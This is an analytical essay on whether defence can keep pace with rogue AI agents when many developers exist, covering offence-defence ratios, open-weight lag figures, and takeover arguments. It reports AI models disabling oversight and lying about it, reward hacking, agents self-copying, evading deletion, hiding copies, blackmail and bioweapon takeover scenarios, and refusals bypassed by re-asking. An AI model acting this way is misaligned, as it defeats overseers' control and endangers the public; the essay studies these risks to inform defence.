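# Rogue AI agents in a world of many developers: can defence keep pace with attack?

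## Rogue agents, many developers and the balance between attack and defence

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a payment account. For example, it can find a flight, fill in the booking form and pay, while a chatbot can only tell its user which flights are available. A rogue agent is one that nobody can readily stop and that either acts against the instructions or interests of the people responsible for it or was released to cause harm.

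The last condition excludes an agent that deletes the wrong folder but halts when its user closes the program, which is only a malfunction. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a far more severe case, loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Experts disagree sharply about how likely that is. Some think it could end in human extinction, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Much less severe cases also count as rogue, such as an agent that copies itself onto a stranger's server and takes a security team a week to remove.

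Many companies sell AI agents, and some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Developers cannot control or recall the downloaded copies. This is close to a multipolar world, in which many independent actors hold AI systems of roughly comparable power. If a single company made every capable agent, rogue agents would mostly be that company's problem to solve. With many developers, the question is whether people, helped by AI systems that behave well, could protect the world against those that don't.

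### How an agent goes rogue

Researchers call an AI agent misaligned when its aims differ from its operator's. This can happen without anyone intending it, because developers train a model rather than write out its goals line by line, and they cannot fully predict the resulting behaviour. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned the wrong goal, even though that goal fitted the training perfectly. Feedback can cause a different problem. In another experiment, systems that received feedback on their answers got better at convincing human judges that they were right, without getting more answers right.

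An agent with no wider aims can also cause trouble by pursuing a narrow task past its permitted limits. The mild form is reward hacking, where a model finds a shortcut that scores well on a test without doing the intended task. In a more serious laboratory case, researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Such behaviour led to a real breach in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

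Misaligned aims and overzealous pursuit of a task overlap, since a badly specified task is itself a wrong aim. But a defender should probably expect different behaviour to follow from each. An agent pursuing a test score gains little from hiding or spreading once it has the score, whereas both are useful to an agent with a lasting aim.

Some people release an agent so that it will do harm, or at least escape human control. The obvious motive is malice. Bengio and colleagues add two others, the belief that humans ought to have less control over AI and an attachment to AI systems that may lead some users to want the restrictions gone. They consider it very uncertain how common such people are and whether they could steer a powerful system towards these ends. A deliberately released agent may be working exactly as designed. The technical term is "intent-aligned", which means that the system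 tries to do what its operator wants, whether or not the operator's aims are good.

Some harms from agents don't involve a rogue agent. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an essay on the website of the security writer Bruce Schneier, opens with a fictional crisis in 2028 in which every agent does its job. A minor bug at one internet provider prompts companies' agents to rent servers elsewhere, agents at the other providers mistake the rush for an attack and lock customers out, and the disruption spreads to power grids and stock markets. Such cascades may well deserve more attention, but they involve no adversary to defeat, and stopping one requires better coordination between systems.

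### The price of attack and the price of defence

The terms "offence" and "defence" come from the study of war. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis wrote that the offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own, and that the defence has the advantage when the reverse is true. He also distinguished two questions that people tend to confuse. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. The second is whether a state does better to strike or to wait, given the forces it already has.

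The question about dollars applies to AI agents, but the wording about territory does not, because a rogue agent has no army to destroy and no border to hold. For AI agents, the offence-defence balance is the ratio D/A, where D is the cost of preventing or surviving an attack and A is the cost of attacking successfully. In an invented example, breaking into a hospital's network costs $10,000, and preventing the break-in, or getting the hospital running again afterwards, costs $50,000. The ratio is five, so the offence has the advantage.

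Attackers can still lose when the ratio favours them. Defenders with ten times the attackers' money can afford a ratio of five, so the outcome depends on who holds the resources as well as on what each side's tools can do. The ratio may itself shift as both sides grow. Surviving an attack can also mean recovering from it quickly. If a defender cannot keep intruders out but can restore everything from backups within an hour, the attack is hardly worth launching.

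The balance between attack and defence varies by domain. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, otto.barten and Martin (2025) give estimates, which they call speculative, that biology at present strongly favours offence, software moderately favours it, and the balance in physical defence depends on context. It is also not always possible to tell defensive tools from offensive ones. For example, an engineer trying to fix a flaw in a program and a thief trying to exploit it use the same skill to find it. Jervis treated whether the two can be told apart as a second variable, and thought it decisive for whether states could make themselves safe without frightening their neighbours.

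People also misjudge the balance between attack and defence, even when they have every reason to get it right. Jervis recounts that before 1914 most European decision makers expected a short war, because Bismarck's wars had been quick and had done the winner little harm. Trenches and machine guns instead gave the defence an overwhelming advantage, which the armies discovered when they attacked. This alone is reason for some suspicion of confident claims that AI favours either attack or defence.

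### How far capable agents have spread

About a dozen seems a fair guess for the number of serious developers near the frontier, though it could easily be off by several. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, documents that describe how a developer plans to manage the risks of more capable models. This count is an imperfect proxy because companies far from the frontier can write such documents, and those at the frontier can decline to, since most such measures are voluntary. The models that researchers compared in 2026 came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China, among others.

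The number of agents at work is much harder to estimate. Bengio and colleagues put the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more, but that figure counts people, many of whom only chat. A firm can also start a thousand copies of an agent and shut them all down within hours, so the number can change quickly. A full count is impossible for open-weight models, because the copies run on private machines that outsiders cannot see.

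Researchers can measure how quickly the abilities of the best closed models, which users reach only through the developer's own service, appear in models that anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does this with an index that combines many measures of capability. Over the first months of 2026, the gap between the two on that index averaged 8 points, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, also has figures for narrower skills.

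*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers hacking in more detail. AISI gave open-weight models 70 short tasks, ranging from problems a technically minded novice could solve to problems for a specialist with ten years' experience. It also tested them on simulated company networks. Taking over the one network it reports in detail requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI then looked for closed models that had done equally well and compared their release dates with those of the open-weight models.

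| Date of finding | Measured by | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | AISI, internal tests | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking (GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro) | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
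| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 months |

The hacking figures come from different tests of different models, so the apparent narrowing and widening of the gap may not be a trend, and the October figure does not show that the lag has grown since July. AISI warned against projecting its result forward. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded, and no open-weight model it had tested had yet repeated them. In a later test, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI and its American counterpart found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 and set a new record for open-weight models, but was still far behind the leading American ones.

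The general figures may understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, which developers have less chance to prepare for, and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Its data are imperfect, and some of the extra gap may come from outside hosting companies that run the open models badly. Even if the correction is right, a four-month gap would grow only to about eight months, which is not long to repair the world's software.

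Cost and hardware are also weak barriers. One full-length attempt on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheapest model also got less far. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from a year earlier or less. AISI's networks had no active defenders, so these results don't show that an open-weight model could take over a well-guarded company. They do show roughly how long the adaptation buffer is, meaning the time between a capability first appearing in a restricted model and its becoming widely available. Defenders with access to the restricted model can use those months to fix the weaknesses it can exploit.

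### Why one well-behaved model does not settle the matter

If one company solved alignment completely, so that its agents never acted against their operators' wishes, its competitors' agents would be no safer unless the competitors adopted the method. Bengio and colleagues note that competition can push companies to spend less on safeguards when they are costly or slow to develop.

Open-weight models make the difficulty worse. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. AISI points out that the developer permanently loses these options once the weights are public. The remaining safeguard is mostly training the model to refuse harmful requests, which someone with the weights can often undo. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals just by asking again, and The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking without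 objection. Open weights also offer privacy, low cost and the chance to do research that requires access to them, and defenders share these benefits.

If every model in the world were intent-aligned, agents would do what their operators want, but operators want different things. otto.barten and Martin point to owners who would like their AI to take over because they think it would run the world better, and to owners who do not regard their system as a threat when others do. They conclude that the danger may remain in a world of many agents even if alignment were technically solved. The logic is hard to fault, but how much it should worry anyone depends on how many such owners there are and what they could achieve.

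The chance of a rogue agent rises with the number of operators. If each of N independent operators has a probability p of producing one in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a thousand, a figure chosen only for illustration, that chance is about 1.2 per cent a year with 12 operators and about 63 per cent with 1,000. Real operators are not independent, since they copy one another's models and mistakes, and they are far from equally dangerous. Still, making one operator perfectly safe leaves the risk from all the others.

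The formula covers only whether a rogue agent appears somewhere. What happens next depends on the balance between attack and defence, which informed people disagree about. Some think defence will fail, because attacks take few resources and so many people can launch them that one will eventually do irreparable damage. Others think defence can succeed, because well-behaved systems will have far more resources and a rogue agent must get through many steps undetected. A third group thinks the strongest systems must remain under the control of a few actors, because defenders can't count on stopping an agent as capable as their own.

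## The case that defence cannot keep pace

Writers who expect defence to fail usually argue for one or two steps and leave the rest to the reader. Assembled from several of them, the whole argument runs like this:

1. Many independent operators will run AI agents capable of catastrophic harm.
2. The least careful of those operators, or the most hostile, sets the level of risk for everyone.
3. An attacker needs to succeed only once and can choose where, while defenders must cover every weak point all the time.
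4. Defenders must respect the law, national borders, the rights of AI systems' owners and public opinion. Rogue agents need not.
5. Threats do not deter an agent that has nothing to lose.
6. Nobody can recover from the worst attacks, so one failure is enough.

If all six premises hold, some attack eventually succeeds and defenders get no chance to recover. People tend to leave out the premise about recovery, though the conclusion depends heavily on it. Without it, the argument would describe something like burglary, where the attacker also needs only one open window but societies have tolerated the losses for centuries.

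### One success is enough

otto.barten and Martin call the imbalance between attackers and defenders the "many-to-one" problem, and they think it explains why offence has so often won in the past. A company with 5,000 computers has to secure all of them, while an intruder needs one. But history is less one-sided than that. In the First World War armies broke into enemy trenches many times without winning the war, because the defenders had further lines behind the first. A breach is decisive only if it gives the attacker everything.

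Safety engineers call this use of further lines of defence the Swiss cheese model. Each layer has holes, but an attack gets through only where the holes in all the layers line up. If three layers each miss one attack in ten, and their failures are unrelated, one attack in a thousand gets past all three.

otto.barten and Martin favour layered defence, but they also describe a way for it to break down, which they call the single domain theorem. Suppose that victory in one domain, such as hacking, persuasion or biotechnology, is sufficient by itself for taking over the world. If attackers can win in that domain, then "offense breaks defense in its entirety", however strong the defences are elsewhere. Their example is an agent that escapes from its training environment and persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction. It fires the weapon and threatens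 to fire again unless people obey. Excellent vaccines and unbreakable bank security would do nothing to stop it.

The theorem is true by definition. If winning in a domain is sufficient for takeover, and attackers win there, then they have taken over. But the theorem gives no reason to think that such a domain exists, so the argument depends entirely on evidence about particular domains. otto.barten and Martin call their example hypothetical and say it is unclear how strong an agent's abilities in one domain would have to be for takeover, though they find it plausible that being able to make an extremely deadly bioweapon would be enough.

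Their example also spans more than one domain. The escape requires hacking, or at least a badly secured laboratory. Getting someone to make the copy requires persuasion, firing the weapon requires control of a military system, and the threat works only if the agent survives long enough to repeat it. Defenders could stop the sequence at any of these four points. If they had an even chance at each, and the chances were independent, one attempt in 16 would succeed. That is still alarming for a weapon of mass destruction, but it is far from every defence failing. Optimists base their own case, the attacker's dilemma, on the number of steps an attack requires.

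It also matters whether the attacker wants to rule or only to destroy. A pathogen that killed most people would not by itself put an agent in charge, and it would remove the workers who keep the agent's power supply and computers running. That loss would not deter an agent with no interest in surviving. A domain could therefore be sufficient for extinction but not for takeover, so the theorem needs to be restated for each outcome.

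A government that spends heavily on cyber security and neglects biology may look well defended on average but still be exposed to a biological attack. otto.barten and Martin call layered defence the most promising approach but conclude that the balance between attack and defence remains uncertain. They illustrate the approach with LogiCore-7, a fictional AI system that runs logistics for a group of companies. It passes every alignment test, then hides copies of itself in connected systems and breaks into warehouse controls. Separate monitors detect odd network traffic and unusual use of computing power, and people isolate the system in time. Because the scenario is fictional, it illustrates how the layers could work together but is not evidence that they would.

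### Law, consent and nothing to lose

otto.barten and Martin's defender is an intent-aligned AI system, so it obeys people who are themselves subject to the law. It cannot copy itself onto strangers' servers, pay for helpers with stolen money or break into a suspect machine in another country. A rogue agent can do all of these things. The exact limits depend on the legal form of the defender. A private security company has few powers outside its clients' systems, for instance, and a police force must normally wait for a crime on its own territory. If an agent gained power purely by persuading people, without breaking any law, the police might never have grounds to step in.

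A defender's options also depend on the agent's owner. If the agent has escaped and the owner wants it back under control, the defender can ask the owner for permission to stop it. If the owner supports the agent's bid for power or sees no danger in it, perhaps only a public authority could act, and the rules would vary by country.

Public opinion constrains defenders even where the law is permissive. A powerful AI system that broke the law to protect people would probably frighten them, and the more powerful the system, the stronger the backlash. otto.barten and Martin imagine an extreme case in which the backlash is so strong that the defender would have to take over the world before it could act even slightly outside the law, though a takeover would hardly count as a successful defence.

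Defenders also gain a lot from being lawful, as otto.barten and Martin acknowledge. They can have money, staff, open communications, public credibility and help from the authorities. An agent hiding on a rented server has to keep its payments and messages from attracting attention, while a defender can ask the hosting company to disconnect the machine. Governments can also change the rules, though otto.barten and Martin warn that looser rules could create new dangers and might be hard to pass. Legal limits on defenders probably matter most when an attack is over within hours, before any court or parliament can respond. Against an agent that needs months to build resources, a defender's access to institutions could easily be worth more than the freedom to steal.

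Rogue agents may attack early because they have nothing to lose. Many people expect instead that a sensible misaligned system would behave well until it was sure of winning, but otto.barten and Martin give three reasons to doubt this. A misaligned system may expect its developer to delete it, and so prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat. It may have a lesser goal than world domination. Or it may overestimate its chances. They quote the philosopher Toby Ord, who points out that a model due for replacement within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance at all. They picture a "blitz" of cyberattacks on power, finance and communications, attempts to have known pathogens made, and mass blackmail, all meant to cause enough chaos for the agent to survive and gather resources.

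A desperate agent would be hard to deter. But desperate agents attack before they are ready, so they lose more often than patient ones, and defenders would learn what to fix from each failed attempt. Defenders are much better off facing a series of premature attacks than a single well-prepared one, provided that none of the premature attacks kills millions of people.

### What the numbers do and don't show

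Even very good defences may fail if enough agents test them. The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose operators run 1,000,000 deployments of capable agents, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of going rogue in a given year. That gives an average of 10 rogue agents a year. Suppose defenders have a 99% chance of stopping each one, and any agent they fail to stop causes a catastrophe.

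If N deployments each have a yearly chance p of going rogue, and defences stop each rogue agent with probability s, the expected number of catastrophes a year is λ = N × p × (1 − s). If the events are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is very close to 1 − e^(−λ), where e is about 2.718. Here λ is 0.1, so the chance is about 9.5 per cent.

| Deployments | Chance of stopping each rogue agent | Chance of catastrophe in one year | Chance of catastrophe in ten years |
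|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 99% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 million | 99.9% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 99% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 million | 99.9% | 9.5% | 63% |

With ten times as many deployments, defenders must cut their failure rate to a tenth to keep the overall risk the same. This is the calculation's most useful result, because it makes the vague worry about "many agents" precise. The percentages themselves are of little use, since nobody knows p or s and the calculation depends on some doubtful assumptions.

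The calculation assumes that agents go rogue independently. But many deployments run the same model, so a single flaw could affect thousands at once. If 1,000 agents went rogue together about once a century, instead of 10 every year, the long-run average would be the same. At a stopping rate of 99 per cent, at least one of the thousand would almost certainly get through, but only about once a century, so the yearly chance of catastrophe would fall from 9.5 per cent to about 1 per cent. It would stay near 1 per cent even if the thousand overwhelmed the defence completely.

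That result is less reassuring than it seems, because defenders who face a thousand rogue agents once a century may have had no practice, which dealing with 10 a year would give them. The defenders' own AI systems might also run on the flawed model.

The calculation also treats all rogue agents as equally dangerous. If nine in ten are feeble and defenders always stop them, but defenders stop only 90 per cent of the dangerous tenth, the overall stopping rate is still 99 per cent and the yearly risk is still about 9.5 per cent. The estimate goes wrong when people base the stopping rate on past incidents that involved only feeble agents. If defenders had just an even chance of stopping each dangerous agent, the yearly risk would be about 39 per cent, and a perfect record against feeble agents would give no sign of it. But if only one rogue agent in a thousand were capable of causing a catastrophe,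 and defenders stopped 90 per cent of those, the yearly risk would be 0.1 per cent. Most agents that escape are presumably far from capable of ending civilisation, and an agent can go undetected on a server for a year without causing a catastrophe.

The simple argument from large numbers also assumes that the stopping rate never changes. If defenders start at 99 per cent and halve their failure rate every year, the total risk over all future years is only about 18 per cent. If agents improve faster than defenders, so that the failure rate doubles every year, the risk reaches about 95 per cent within five years. Whether the failure rate rises or falls matters far more than where it starts.

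### Good AI against bad AI

The optimistic view these writers have in mind is that well-behaved AI systems will outnumber and outperform the rest. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, expressed this view to TIME in January 2024. He wanted developers to open the technology up as widely as possible, so that progress would be fast and "the bad guys always trail behind". After that, he said, "it's my good AI against your bad AI". He argued that smarter, better-behaved systems would take down any AI system deliberately built to dominate others, much as police or armies do.

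The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open-source AI. LeCun answered that many Americans have access to very powerful weapons. His example may hurt his case more than it helps. American police can overpower almost any armed individual, but they often arrive after the shooting. Society can withstand these delays because one person with a gun can do only limited damage.

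Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, argued in 2024 that a majority of good AI systems might not defeat a minority of rogue ones. He thinks the outcome depends on the balance between defence and attack, and he asks readers to think about "lethal first strikes". He was responding, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, to the claim that if everyone had their own human-level AI system, the good ones would win because there are more good people. He also argues that an owner's goodwill doesn't guarantee that the owner's system will behave well.

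A rogue AI could choose the kind of attack that most favours the attacker. Bengio's main example is a bioweapon, which could be developed in secret and released all at once. The disease would spread exponentially while defenders looked for a cure. He argues that armies rarely use bioweapons because the disease may infect their own side, and even if they have a cure, it may fail once the pathogen mutates. That risk would not deter a rogue AI whose goal was to eliminate humanity.

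The best reply is that a rogue AI that wanted to survive would be foolish to kill everyone, because today's AI systems depend on people to run power stations, repair data centres and make chips. Bengio's own essay points towards this reply. When he explains why a self-preserving AI might want to get rid of humanity, he imagines systems that no longer need humans because they can control robots for physical work. Until such robots exist, a self-preserving AI has a strong reason to hold back. An agent would still be dangerous if it did not care whether it survived, or if it wrongly thought it could manage without people.

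The argument also relies heavily on the assumption that an attacker can prepare "in silence". Someone has to obtain materials, use a laboratory and test the result, and each step could expose the plan. Well-behaved AI might help to spot these steps.

Still, Bengio is clearly right, against LeCun, that having more good systems does not guarantee safety if some attacks are over before those systems can respond. But he is arguing for caution under uncertainty, which is much weaker than claiming that defence must fail. He says we should definitely try to find countermeasures, and his essay as a whole asks for very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about.

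### Herd's race to attack first

Bengio worries mostly about AI systems that turn against people. Seth Herd, who works on alignment, thinks disaster is frighteningly likely even if every system obeys its owner. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), he predicts that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person at most mental work, will follow human orders. Its owners could then try a pivotal act, a drastic step that stops anyone else from building AGI. Herd expects such a step to be risky or bloody if progress is fairly gradual, so the owners may not dare to take it. If they don't, AGI spreads until many people control systems that can improve their own intelligence, with each improvement helping to produce the next.

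At that point, Herd asks how long it will be before someone tells their AGI to hide, improve itself and take over. Better network security would not be enough, because the AGI could operate off the network by setting up factories that build more factories, underground or far from Earth if necessary. It could use the extra resources to make itself more intelligent and keep inventing weapons until one was good enough, and whoever starts this process first would probably win.

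Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma that many players play only once. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the others, whatever they do, although everyone would be better off if nobody did. The comparison is only partly right. If most owners would prefer a shared peace to ruling alone, waiting is the best choice for each of them as long as they trust the rest to wait. The main difficulty is the owner who would prefer to rule, and the fear this owner creates in everyone else. Herd emphasises this in the discussion below his essay, where he predicts that the worst people will tend to attack first because decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction.

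One commenter there noticed an apparent contradiction. If the first attack wins, a pivotal act must also be feasible, because winning means stopping all rivals. Herd accepted that the same abilities make both possible, but he worries that responsible owners will put off using them until a ruthless owner does. This answers the objection, but his prediction now depends on the psychology of a few very powerful people, which is hard to forecast.

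Another commenter raised probably the best objection, which is that defenders can grow exponentially too. Suppose both sides' factories double every month. If both start growing at the same time, the ratio between them never changes. If defenders start with a thousand times the attacker's resources, the attacker needs about ten months of growth to draw level, while the defenders neither notice nor grow. Herd replied that the attacker would get this head start because responsible owners would be reluctant to turn the Moon, let alone the Earth, over to military production. He may be right about their reluctance, but they could look for an enemy's factories, and start building once they found one, without going that far.

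The hidden factories are the least convincing part of the scenario. Nobody has built a factory that can copy itself without human help, and one that could would need ore, machinery and a lot of electricity, and would give off heat. Herd expects robotics to make such production possible within a few years after AGI begins to develop new technology quickly. Even then, the attacker would have to hide an industrial economy from rivals whose AI systems were searching for it.

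Secrecy also matters in a more general version of the argument, which Herd quotes from Eli Tyre. The case for a pivotal act depends on two conditions. Conflict between powerful AI systems must come to depend on a technology that favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and someone must be able to develop and use that technology cheaply or quietly. Tyre finds these conditions very reasonable because of adverse selection: an attacker looks through all the possible weapons and picks the one that suits it best, so the typical weapon is irrelevant. This is a good point, and the doubts about Herd's factories don't undermine it. The second condition also suggests that defenders could block an attack by making it expensive or conspicuous, even if they could not protect its target.

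Another commenter doubted that AGI would change the situation so much, pointing out that nuclear and biological weapons already favour attack and the world has survived them. Herd answered that AGI might let an attacker win without being destroyed in return, and that it could spread to far more owners than the nine states with nuclear weapons. Someone else suggested that every owner would have a superhuman adviser, which would presumably warn them if attacking first would end in disaster. Herd hoped so, but he was not sure that a better cooperative strategy existed for the advisers to recommend.

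Herd thinks physics favours attack, because releasing a lot of energy is easier than building something that can withstand it, but he says in the same discussion that the reality is unknown. He also thinks the world could survive a handful of superintelligent systems under the control of a few governments, though not indefinitely.

### If the attacker is superintelligent

The most pessimistic writers believe that comparisons with human conflict no longer hold once an attacker is far more intelligent than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AIs "a dicey affair" in *Resources for Chapter 6*, a companion page to the chapter "We'd Lose" in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

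One reason for this pessimism is that defenders prepare for attacks they can imagine. A superintelligence might invent a weapon that leaves them as unprepared as a medieval castle facing a modern army. Herd lists some possibilities, including drone strikes on rival data centres, faked messages that set off a nuclear war, redirected asteroids and making the Sun explode. The first two use existing technology, while nobody knows how to do the last. The range of this list mainly shows how hard it is to reason about an opponent whose abilities have no stated limit.

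The other worry is that a superintelligence could hide copies of itself on a few obscure computers and wait, perhaps for years, while people believed they had shut it down. If the authorities responded to an incident by switching off every advanced AI system, they would lose the only systems able to find the copies.

Because of these possibilities, Herd wrote in a comment on otto.barten and Martin's post that the defences they propose could work against AGI but not against a superintelligence able to invent and plan at a truly superhuman level. He thought the defences would improve safety for months to years, which might still be crucial until something better was available.

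The obvious reply is that in a multipolar world the defenders would have superintelligent systems too, so they would not be hopelessly outmatched. Their systems could also invent new weapons, work out how to counter them, and guess where a copy of a similar system would hide. Defenders would also have far more computers, laboratories and factories, which matters because inventing a weapon usually takes experiments as well as thought.

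Defenders could be at a disadvantage even if they were as intelligent as the attackers. They might refuse to blackmail people or gamble with millions of lives, and they might lose time if humans insisted on approving every move. Handing the whole defence over to AI systems would remove that delay, but it would also mean trusting those systems with the power that people were afraid of losing.

The pessimists' case is strongest when one system is far ahead of all the others, which is not so in a world of many comparable developers. A gap could still open if a hidden agent improved itself while everyone else held back. But the agent would have to progress faster on a few stolen or rented machines than the leading companies do with the world's largest data centres, and nobody has shown how it could.

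## The case that well-behaved systems and dispersed defence can hold

People who expect defence to hold start from the fact that a rogue agent has fewer resources than everyone else combined. This advantage only helps if defenders can turn resources into safety about as efficiently as an attacker turns them into harm.

### Copying whatever works

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines that unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 per cent. He hopes that at least 99 per cent of the universe's resources would then go to things humans like. His argument, which he takes from Jessica Taylor, divides the humans into 99 groups, each as good at acquiring influence as the AI. The AI and the groups are then 100 equal players competing for a fixed total, so by symmetry each should expect 1 per cent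 of it, and the humans together should expect 99 per cent.

The symmetry holds only if humans can match whatever the AI does. Christiano therefore assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that captures as much "flexible influence", roughly, influence its holder can later use for any purpose. If a rogue agent trades shares and buys data centres with the profits, a well-behaved system with the same starting money can do so too. He calls this the strategy-stealing assumption, after a proof in game theory in which one player borrows the other's winning strategy. The rogue agent would still keep its 1 per cent share, and the hope is only that it could not turn that into 50 per cent.

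Christiano offers the assumption as a premise for other arguments and as something researchers should try to make true, and he accepts that it can fail. People who care less than the AI about the distant future will put less into shaping it, which gives the AI a one-time advantage. People may also hand their resources to an unaligned system because they mistakenly think it is a good idea. Even after researchers have learned how to align AI, many developers may be focused on other things.

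Wei Dai, who debated the essay with him, objected that an owner may not recognise a complicated strategy as a good one. A system that defers to its owner will then pass it up, while a rogue agent has no owner to hold it back. Christiano answered that owners can give very broad instructions, such as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". He added that the system would have learned from an even more capable AI, so it would know everything the rogue agent knew about which resources are worth having. Dai complained that Christiano seemed to mean the owner's narrow wishes when arguing that such systems are safe, and broad ones when arguing that they can compete. Christiano replied that he had meant what the owner would want on reflection. That may clear up the wording, but the owner still has to trust the system's judgement about plans the owner cannot follow.

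The assumption has a more basic weakness when applied to defence, because copying an attack does not protect anyone from it. Taylor's players compete for a fixed total, so whatever one loses another gains. A pathogen that kills half the population shrinks the total, and being able to make their own pathogen does not make the survivors safer. So the assumption is fairly reassuring about an agent that tries to get rich, but much less so about one that wants to cause destruction.

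The symmetry can also break if a small lead helps its holder extend it. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, explained in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that exponential growth preserves the ratios of power between AI systems, but growth faster than exponential lets whoever is slightly ahead pull further ahead. The worst case, he said, is a sudden leap, such as a discovery that multiplies computing power by a hundred, because its owner could find all the other improvements first.

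### One power or many

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how likely a single AI system is to end up dominating all others if at least one power-seeking artificial general intelligence exists. They call this the polarity problem. They argue that humanity would probably be safer with many such systems than with one.

Suppose each new system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a friendly ruler. If a large number survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side. People might also keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do in international politics. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer many systems, but they concede that systems of equal strength might fight for a long time and kill people as a side effect. If lasting conflict were likely enough, relying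 on a single system could be safer.

How much it helps to have many AI systems depends on whether they fail independently. If each of ten systems has an independent 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is about 65 per cent. But systems from ten companies that train on similar data with similar methods are not independent. If all of them shared the same flaw or none did, the chance would be 10 per cent, the same as with a single system. Even if one of the ten were aligned, it might lose to the other nine. The argument therefore supports variety among developers, and the number of companies is a poor measure of that.

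Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then model whether many systems would survive at all. The first system starts preparing an attack as soon as it can, and the next one starts preparing a defence when it reaches the same stage. The first system wins if

attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far the second system is behind. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 10 and the lag is 15, the defence is ready on day 25 and both survive. With a lag of 60 days it would be ready on day 70, which is 40 days too late. In one of their illustrations the lag is probably a matter of months, while attack and defence each take days, and a single winner emerges with a probability of at least 92 per cent. So the same paper that prefers many powers contains a model in which, on quite imaginable numbers, only one survives.

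The model is harsh on defenders. Its first system always attacks, nobody bargains, and there is only one round. It is generous to them in treating every finished defence as perfect. But the assumption that matters most here is that the attacker is ahead. A criminal who releases an agent built on a downloaded model is usually behind, since AISI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. If defenders have a head start, the attack succeeds only if

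head start + attack time < defence time.

A four-month head start gives defenders enough time for a software repair that takes three months, but not for replacing a power grid's control equipment, which takes three years. They would have to start the replacement long before the dangerous model appeared, which is a good reason to begin such slow work now, whatever one thinks of superintelligence.

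### Making the world harder to hurt

Buterin calls this slow work d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, an idea he introduced in *My techno-optimism* (2023). "Differential" means that people choose which technologies to speed up. He argues that they should favour the ones that help defenders more than attackers, and among those, the ones that don't give more power to a central authority.

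Most of the technologies Buterin has in mind are unglamorous. *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) lists better fortifications and Starlink satellite internet as protection against physical attack. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) adds solar panels and batteries, which keep a town running when the grid fails. He wants wastewater monitoring, air filters, pocket air testers, and vaccines whose recipes anyone can use to protect against disease. He likes prediction markets and Community Notes, which lets users of a social network attach corrections to posts, as defences against deception. In computing, he favours zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a fact, such as being over 18, without revealing anything else.

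Vitalik Buterin argues that defence should not depend on a central authority, because the authority may be the source of the danger. He points out that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. He wants tools that protect people without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". An air filter meets this standard very well because nobody can attack a city with one, but a program that finds software flaws meets it badly because attackers can use it too. The d/acc label is therefore much easier to apply in public health than in computing.

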